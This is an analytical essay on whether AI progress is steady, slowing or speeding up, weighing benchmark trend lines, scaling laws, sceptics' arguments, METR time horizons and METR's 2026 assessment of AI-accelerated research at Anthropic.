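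Still, progress was hard to predict. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best MMLU score in June 2022. The median forecast was 57.1%, about ten points too low. Margondai and colleagues note that scores on the test have since passed 90% and that 6.5% of its questions have errors in the official answers, so it can measure little further progress.

### Gains that disappeared on replication

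Published records can also rise steadily without much real progress. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which lets a user find, for example, other photographs of the same bird. Papers in the field had claimed to double the accuracy of methods about ten years old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim retrained old and new methods with the same network, searched equally thoroughly for good settings for each, and found that the improvements over time had been "marginal at best". Some earlier papers had compared a new method on a stronger network with an old one on a weaker network, and some had used the test data to choose their settings.

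Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach had found much the same in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods often beat six of those seven. In language modelling, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom (2017) showed that a carefully tuned standard network design from the 1990s outperformed several newer ones.

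These studies weaken any argument that adds up the gains claimed in papers. The best systems could still have improved, because larger networks and more data can raise a field's best results even while researchers spend years on useless variations. Replication has also confirmed some gains. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet. Every model scored lower on it, but the models that had done better on the old test also did better on the new one.

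### Epoch's line since September 2024

The strongest current evidence for steady progress is Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI designed the scale to be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. The table compares some of these models with the line.

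| Model | Release | Score | Epoch's line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

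GPT-5 Pro is the furthest of the 13 models from the trend line, falling short of it by about eight weeks of progress. The line passes through the uncertainty interval of every model that has one. Claude Fable 5, which AGI Friday had called a bit above trend, was about two weeks ahead. The frontier gained 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the newest record model in the data. That is about 15 points a year.

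The rate of progress varies widely from one release to the next. It was 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1, less than 2 from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, and 27 from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro. Someone judging by the latest step alone could have concluded in October 2025 that progress had nearly stopped and in December that it was surging, although the trend of 14 points a year described the whole period well.

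The summer of 2026 could have caused the same mistake. Claude Fable 5 still held the record in mid-August, and by the end of that month the trend line was two and a half points above its score. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November, kept the rate at 14 points a year. By 25 November the best score on the index was 173, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*. The September line gives about 168 for that month, with a 90% interval of roughly 165 to 174, so the new record was high but within the expected range.

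If the record belongs to a model from mid-November, the frontier has risen by about 18 points a year since GPT-5, and an earlier release date would make the rate higher. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). However, Epoch AI re-estimates all scores together when it adds results, and the scale has moved since September, when Claude Opus 4.5 had 150.0 points and GPT-5.2 had 153.3. By late November, the GPT-5.2 page listed them at 152 and 155, while GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition. This stretching may explain part of the apparent excess over the old trend line, so it would be premature to call the excess a speed-up before Epoch fits a new line.

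### The change of slope in 2024

The same analysis is also the main problem for the view that progress has been steady. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to non-reasoning models from GPT-4, in March 2023, to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and found a rise of only 6 points a year. An increase from 6 points a year to 14 is not steady progress, even if each line fits its own data well.

A defender can reply that the early line looks flatter because it starts just after a large jump, the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about three points above the line that Epoch AI later drew through its period. It led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for even a third as long. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the record in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. Over the next year, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, with GPT-4.5 holding it at the end. The rate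 of 6 points a year therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year that was not far below the later pace.

An older estimate gives this reply some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the frontier advanced by an average of about 0.6 units a year on its unscaled version of the index. At 20 points per 0.84 units, this is about 14 points a year, the same as the rate since September 2024. But its estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply a gain of only about 0.44 units a year between them, so earlier models, whose scores are the least certain, presumably raise the average a good deal.

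Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extended the data back to December 2021, well before GPT-4, and still found an acceleration, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, though it advises caution with scores from before 2023. The choice of starting point seems to explain some but not most of the gap between 6 and 14. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also notes a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

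*Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports that Anthropic's own index gives the 5.1 release 162.0 points, against 159.5 for Claude Mythos 5, which puts it "exactly on the Mythos-era trend line". This is good evidence that the pace did not change between those releases. It is very weak evidence of steady progress since 2010, because the Mythos era began only in 2026 and progress could have sped up before then.

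### Joining the 2010s to the present

No single index goes back to 2010. METR's series begins with models from 2019, and Epoch's standard index begins with models from 2023. For most of the 2010s there are only separate records for speech, games, translation and vision, which use different scales and each show jumps and stalls.

Overall progress can be steady even when progress on individual tests comes in jumps. Suppose that a new test appears every six months and that models take two years to go from failing it to mastering it. Four tests are then always in progress, and models master two more each year, even though the best score on any one test is flat for most of its history. If progress stalls in one area, as it did on the hardest Atari games, the total hardly changes as long as other areas keep improving.

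It is harder to say whether the 2010s added up to steady progress, and more data of the same kind would not settle it. Epoch's index can link different tests because some systems took more than one of them, but AlphaGo and Microsoft's speech recogniser could not do each other's tasks. Combining their results requires deciding how many percentage points of word error are worth one stone at Go, and depending on that choice, progress over the decade could look steady, accelerating or slowing.

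## The case that progress is slowing

The records of the 2010s have no common unit, but researchers can compare language models by their error in predicting text, and have measured how that error falls as developers use more computing power. The strongest argument that progress is slowing starts from these measurements, because each further gain takes many times more computing power than the one before.

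### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every point in a text, it gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 10% it would be 2.30.

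A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates this loss to a model's compute, data and size. A simple version uses compute alone:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name that follows "she was called". The other term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

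In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

| Training compute | Reducible loss remaining | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
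|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – |
| 10 | 89.1% | 10.9 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 70.8% | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 | 63.1% | 7.7 points |

If the compute in the first row cost $100 million, the compute in the last would cost $1 trillion at the same price per operation. Developers have kept the loss falling by multiplying their compute year after year, which no company can do forever. They also need more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for roughly ten times as much text.

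The figure of a million is uncertain because Kaplan's team fitted its curve as if all of the loss were reducible. Hoffmann's formula includes an irreducible loss and implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the rest. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Both formulas describe diminishing returns, but their estimates of the compute needed to halve the loss they treat as reducible differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Both also hold the training method fixed, while better methods lower the whole curve.

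### Why loss is not capability

A scaling law predicts a model's loss but doesn't directly predict what the model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether a proof is correct, and a better model gives the right choice there a probability of 90% instead of 10%. The average loss falls by only 0.022, even though the better model usually gets that token right.

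Small gains also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) argues that shrinking improvements on single steps therefore produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, and neither assumption is quite true.

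A model's loss can fall because it has memorised more rare surnames, which makes it almost no more useful. The loss curve alone therefore cannot show whether progress in capabilities is slowing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "scaling paradox" to describe how accuracy improves very slowly with compute, yet the resulting systems are impressive.

### The walls of 2018 and 2022

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning might be approaching a wall. He listed ten weaknesses, including its need for enormous amounts of data and its poor performance when a situation changed slightly. He also quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who thought that returns in vision and speech had been diminishing since 2016 or 2017.

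Chollet had a point about image and speech recognition. The ImageNet contest had ended with an error of 2.25%, and speech recognisers had roughly matched professional transcribers. The next large gains came in language. BERT raised the GLUE record by 7.7 points in October 2018, and in 2020 GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, which weakened the complaint about transfer. The complaint about data has held up well, since language models are still trained on far more text than any person could read.

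Marcus took up the theme again in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which may stop holding, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. His evidence included work at Google suggesting that larger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy. A year later, GPT-4 scored nearly 19 points higher on MMLU than the best model of March 2022, which counted against his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. But GPT-4 still invented facts, as OpenAI acknowledged at its release, which supported his concern about reliability.

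### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The reports of November 2024 were better supported because they came from people who had seen the results. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The following month he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, since "we have but one internet".

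OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The model was widely considered a disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which quotes Josh You of Epoch AI. He believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 followed in August. Earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* was drafted before the launch and needed no revision afterwards, which it treats as a sign of how "uneventful" GPT-5 was.

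The finished systems were still improving quickly. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months before the Orion reports. In December 2024 it announced a successor, o3, which it said solved about 25% of FrontierMath problems, where earlier models had solved around 2%. GPT-5 fell almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. The name GPT-5 suggested a comparison with GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, but users had already received most of the improvement through models released in between. In Epoch's table, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and o3-pro scored 147.5 in June, so GPT-5's 150.0 was only 2.5 points above the previous record.

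The critics were right that pretraining gains disappointed for a time, which fits Epoch's slower trend line for non-reasoning models. But they wrongly inferred from this one stage of training that progress as a whole had stalled. Transformer attributed the disappointment to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and expected pretraining to start growing again once the shortage eased.

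### A competing hypothesis

This history also suggests that the steady growth in METR's time horizons might come from two separate waves of improvement, one from bigger base models (the models that pretraining produces, before the later stages of training) and one from reasoning. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) built a statistical model on this idea in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

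Ge and colleagues first fitted a single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises exponentially, passes an inflection point and then levels off. They used the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' choice of error measure explains some of the difference between the two results.

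Ge and colleagues minimised errors in working time, so the longest horizons dominate their fit, whereas METR fits the logarithm of working time, which gives early models equal weight. They put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, which has already passed.

A sigmoid reaches half of its ceiling at the inflection point, so this date implies a maximum. METR measured a horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, the record model just before that date (April), and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, the record model just after it (August). The curve must therefore level off between three hours and about four and a half. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite in late 2025. That estimate has a wide uncertainty interval, but it was already above the single sigmoid's implied ceiling when the preprint appeared in February 2026. Claude Opus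 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on METR's newer suite. GPT-5's horizon is 56% longer on that suite than on the old one, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion only brings it to about seven hours.

The main proposal has separate terms for the two waves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each term follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiply the terms because they think reasoning adds a great deal to a strong base model but little to a weak one. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version matches METR's original seven-month doubling until about July 2026 and then flattens.

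Such a process can look exponential for years, according to a theorem in the same work. If capability is the product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points, each sigmoid contributes its full growth rate until its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. With four technologies, the total growth rate starts at four units and falls to three, two, one and then zero as they mature. On a logarithmic graph, the bend is gradual and easy to miss. But with a fixed list of technologies, the growth rate can only fall, so an acceleration like the one Epoch dates to 2024 requires a new technology.

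Results up to mid-2026 were above both forecasts. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level on the newer suite, it would have reached about eight hours by the spring of 2026. METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. The period after July is the real test of the forecasts, but METR's suite can no longer measure the best models well enough to settle it. On Epoch's index, the record rose from 162.5 points in June to 173 by late November, although Epoch re-estimated the scale in between. In mathematics, Zvi reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, in a form that a computer can check. None of these results look like a plateau, but five months is a short test, and a sigmoid keeps rising for some time after its inflection point.

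Fitting curves to past data is unlikely to settle whether AI progress is slowing. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four growth curves, including one that levels off, fit the task data equally well and differ only in their forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian, whose data run to Claude Mythos, do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but calls the slogan an annoying talking point. The slogan is also incomplete because it doesn't specify when growth will flatten.

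To their credit, Ge and colleagues give dates. They say that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are and that continued exponential growth remains plausible, which is more cautious than the title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The weak point is that they predict a plateau only if there is no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Unless somebody defines a breakthrough in advance, any continued growth can count as evidence of one.

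### Shrinking gains on MMLU

A much weaker argument relies on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as a sign of diminishing returns and as evidence against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate.

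The first figure matches the rise from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gopher in December 2021. Gains shrink near any test's ceiling. The logistic formula behind Epoch's index gives the amount they would have shrunk here if ability had kept rising at the same yearly rate as between those two models.

| Year | Score under steady progress | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44% | – |
| 2021 | 60% | 16.1 |
| 2022 | 74% | 14.2 |
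| 2023 | 85% | 10.4 |
| 2024 | 91% | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 95% | 3.9 |

The yearly gains on MMLU would have shrunk even if progress had not slowed. With steady progress, the yearly gain would have fallen to 3.9 points by 2025, close to the 3.6 that El Louadi reports. This calculation ignores guessing, which would make the decline steeper, and the errors in MMLU's official answers, which lower the ceiling further.

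The ceiling on MMLU scores cannot explain the rise in spending. But the figures come from firms such as PitchBook and CB Insights, which mainly track investment in companies, and they cover far more than the few models that set MMLU records. Dividing this spending by points gained on MMLU, where scores are already near the maximum, does not give a useful estimate of what progress costs.

El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 to show that progress had no inflection point. He calculated the curve by applying a scaling law to the growth of training compute. It would have been smooth however well the models had performed, so it cannot be evidence for or against a change of pace.

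### OpenAI's perplexity series

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the state of pretraining from leaks and the quality of finished products. That November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers use such figures to agree on limits to development.

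Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. A model that splits its probability equally among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts the next token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

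| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

The Microsoft figure is useful because the company used OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft says its model is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

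Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. OpenAI describes a "steep acceleration in 2026" and attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. If the data are sound, pretraining progress at OpenAI did nearly stall, as headlines reported in 2024, and the stall continued well after that year before progress sped up.

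That partly confirms Ge and colleagues' model, in which base capabilities level off after November 2024. It also counts against their forecast, because base models started improving again within about 15 months. They could call whatever changed in 2026 a breakthrough, but OpenAI's explanation sounds more like years of ordinary work producing results at once.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the code equally well, because each token carries more information. This could have hidden real progress in 2023 and 2024, but it would not explain the gains of 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph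 is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, though he notes that the amount of held-out data is small.

Testing models on code can also mislead, because models trained on more code will probably predict it better whether or not they improve at anything else. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general ability because of their training data. Google DeepMind researchers quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

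Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code either. If it were zero, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 16% of the reducible loss; if it were 0.5, the figure would be 37%. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the irreducible loss, with each small gain corresponding to a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but a future slowdown in the series would then be hard to interpret. Working through a problem at length also does not lower a model's perplexity, so the series could not have captured gains from reasoning, the main source of progress in 2024 and 2025.

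### What the sceptics now claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. He thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. His company works on world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions. His claim is about how far language models can eventually go, so rapid gains in mathematics and programming don't contradict it.

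Marcus's view has also become harder to refute with test scores. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated his long-standing call for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software, because both models do better when they can write and run code. His case is reasonable, since a program that executes code is not a neural network. But this argument limits his claim of a wall to neural networks working alone, and OpenAI's 2026 figures, which measure networks working alone, count against that claim.

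Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at Cohere's non-profit laboratory, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. Hooker expects further progress to come from better data, from computation while a model is being used, and from the way systems interact with people and tools. She predicts that scaling up training compute will decline as a method, but other methods could keep up the overall pace of progress.

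Ord comes closest to forecasting a slowdown in the ordinary sense. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He thinks recent benchmark gains overstate progress on other tasks, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and he expects the cost of ever longer reasoning to become a serious limit. He also points out that METR's time horizons could keep rising simply because developers spend more on each attempt. A longer horizon in 2027 would therefore not disprove his forecast by itself.

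## The case that progress is speeding up

Toby Ord forecasts a slowdown around 2027, and the main measures of capability showed no sign of one by late 2026. People who think progress is speeding up make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the pace rose once, around 2024, when developers began to train reasoning models. The second is that it has been rising again since late 2025 because AI now does part of the work of building AI. The 2024 rise could have happened only once, with steady progress at the faster rate afterward. But if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising unless something holds it back.

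### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most careful test of the change in 2024 is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fits eight curves to each of four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
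|---|---|
| One straight line | constant |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | changes once, with a possible jump between the lines |
| A line with at most one bend | constant, or changes once at whatever date fits best |
| Log-augmented line | rises, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | rises as a power of time |
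| Exponential | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | rises so fast that the score becomes infinite on a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted results it had held back. On its own index, for example, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added one more model and repeated the test. The main score was the typical prediction error over the following six months.

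The two straight lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

This is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence about why. Developers began to use more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, and Epoch does not try to separate their effects. Epoch also already knew when reasoning models had appeared when it chose that point as the dividing line. The result does not settle whether the pace kept rising afterwards. The curve that predicted the data best has a constant slope after the change, which fits the view that progress has been steady since 2024, but several of the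 accelerating curves also predicted the data well.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. That may explain why WeirdML showed no speed-up, but Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers and developers have worked hardest to improve models. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than its appearance on three of the four measures suggests.

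### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons also show faster growth since 2024, but the size of the change depends on the first year included. The table gives the doubling times METR calculated in January 2026. The last column shows what the horizon would be after a year of growth at each rate, starting from 5 hours and 20 minutes, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

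| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The horizon would have reached 16 hours in October 2026 at the slowest rate and in April at the fastest. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring, which fits the fastest rate, but this was one model at the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR calculated the doubling times before its March 2026 correction, so the faster rates are probably somewhat too high.

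The 89-day figure largely measures reasoning models, because starting in 2024 leaves out most models without reasoning. The figure also rests on fewer results. When METR first suggested that horizons might have begun to double every three to five months, the estimate depended on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for models as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, which may explain part of the faster doubling.

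*METR Time Horizons* agrees that growth has sped up but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without needing many more chips, but one that already uses half would need far more.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The first evidence of a new speedup came from Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's frontier models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it.

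AI assistance does not seem to have caused this jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it interviewed the people responsible and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI models. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details were sensitive. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated at the time that a larger or better pretraining run may have caused the jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old line.

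Revenue seemed to show an acceleration as well. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But Todd also points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. The total's annual growth rises from 3.7 times to 4.9 and then 6.9, although each company grows at a constant rate.

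### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Stronger evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's description of the material Anthropic shared. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The material included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

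METR's main measurement uses the AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers uncertainty in the growth of the scores, but METR also had to judge how well the scores reflect capability. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is a looser statement of what METR would find plausible than a confidence interval, though Zvi calls it one.

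METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80%, but it is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

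METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. That does not rule out increases in other inputs, such as compute for experiments, staff or data. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. OpenAI said automation played only a lesser role in its own 2026 acceleration. The two companies may simply differ, so METR's estimate for Anthropic should not be applied to the whole industry.

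Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. METR also says much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

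Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as a way to avoid giving others "a roadmap". In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

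### The role of unreleased models

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends partly on three models that people outside Anthropic have never used, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

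Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that there was a single step up with Mythos and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 support that reading because they fall exactly on the trend line of the Mythos era. Zvi thinks the internal models rule it out. They make a lasting rise in the pace more likely, but there are only three of them, covering only a few months.

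Epoch's index of released models shows a speedup well short of a doubling, from 14 points a year to about 18, even with the high score of late November included. Some of the difference could arise because companies' internal models are improving faster than the models they release.

### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

Part of the difference may also come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 points on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had 155. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record with Claude Fable 5. A company that is behind has to improve faster than the leaders to overtake them, and it can do so partly by adopting methods that others have shown to work.

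A related limitation, which METR acknowledges, is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, soon after Claude 3 Opus briefly took the record on Epoch's index. Starting from a high point tends to make the following period look slow, as with Epoch's trend line that began at GPT-4. If a fairer estimate of the old rate were 25% higher, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

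The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But METR saw signs that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world effects, and that some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased again.

These details matter for a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this condition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says that she thinks it already has, based on METR's public findings. Cotra works at METR but did not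 take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared the present with an earlier period's average pace, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace.

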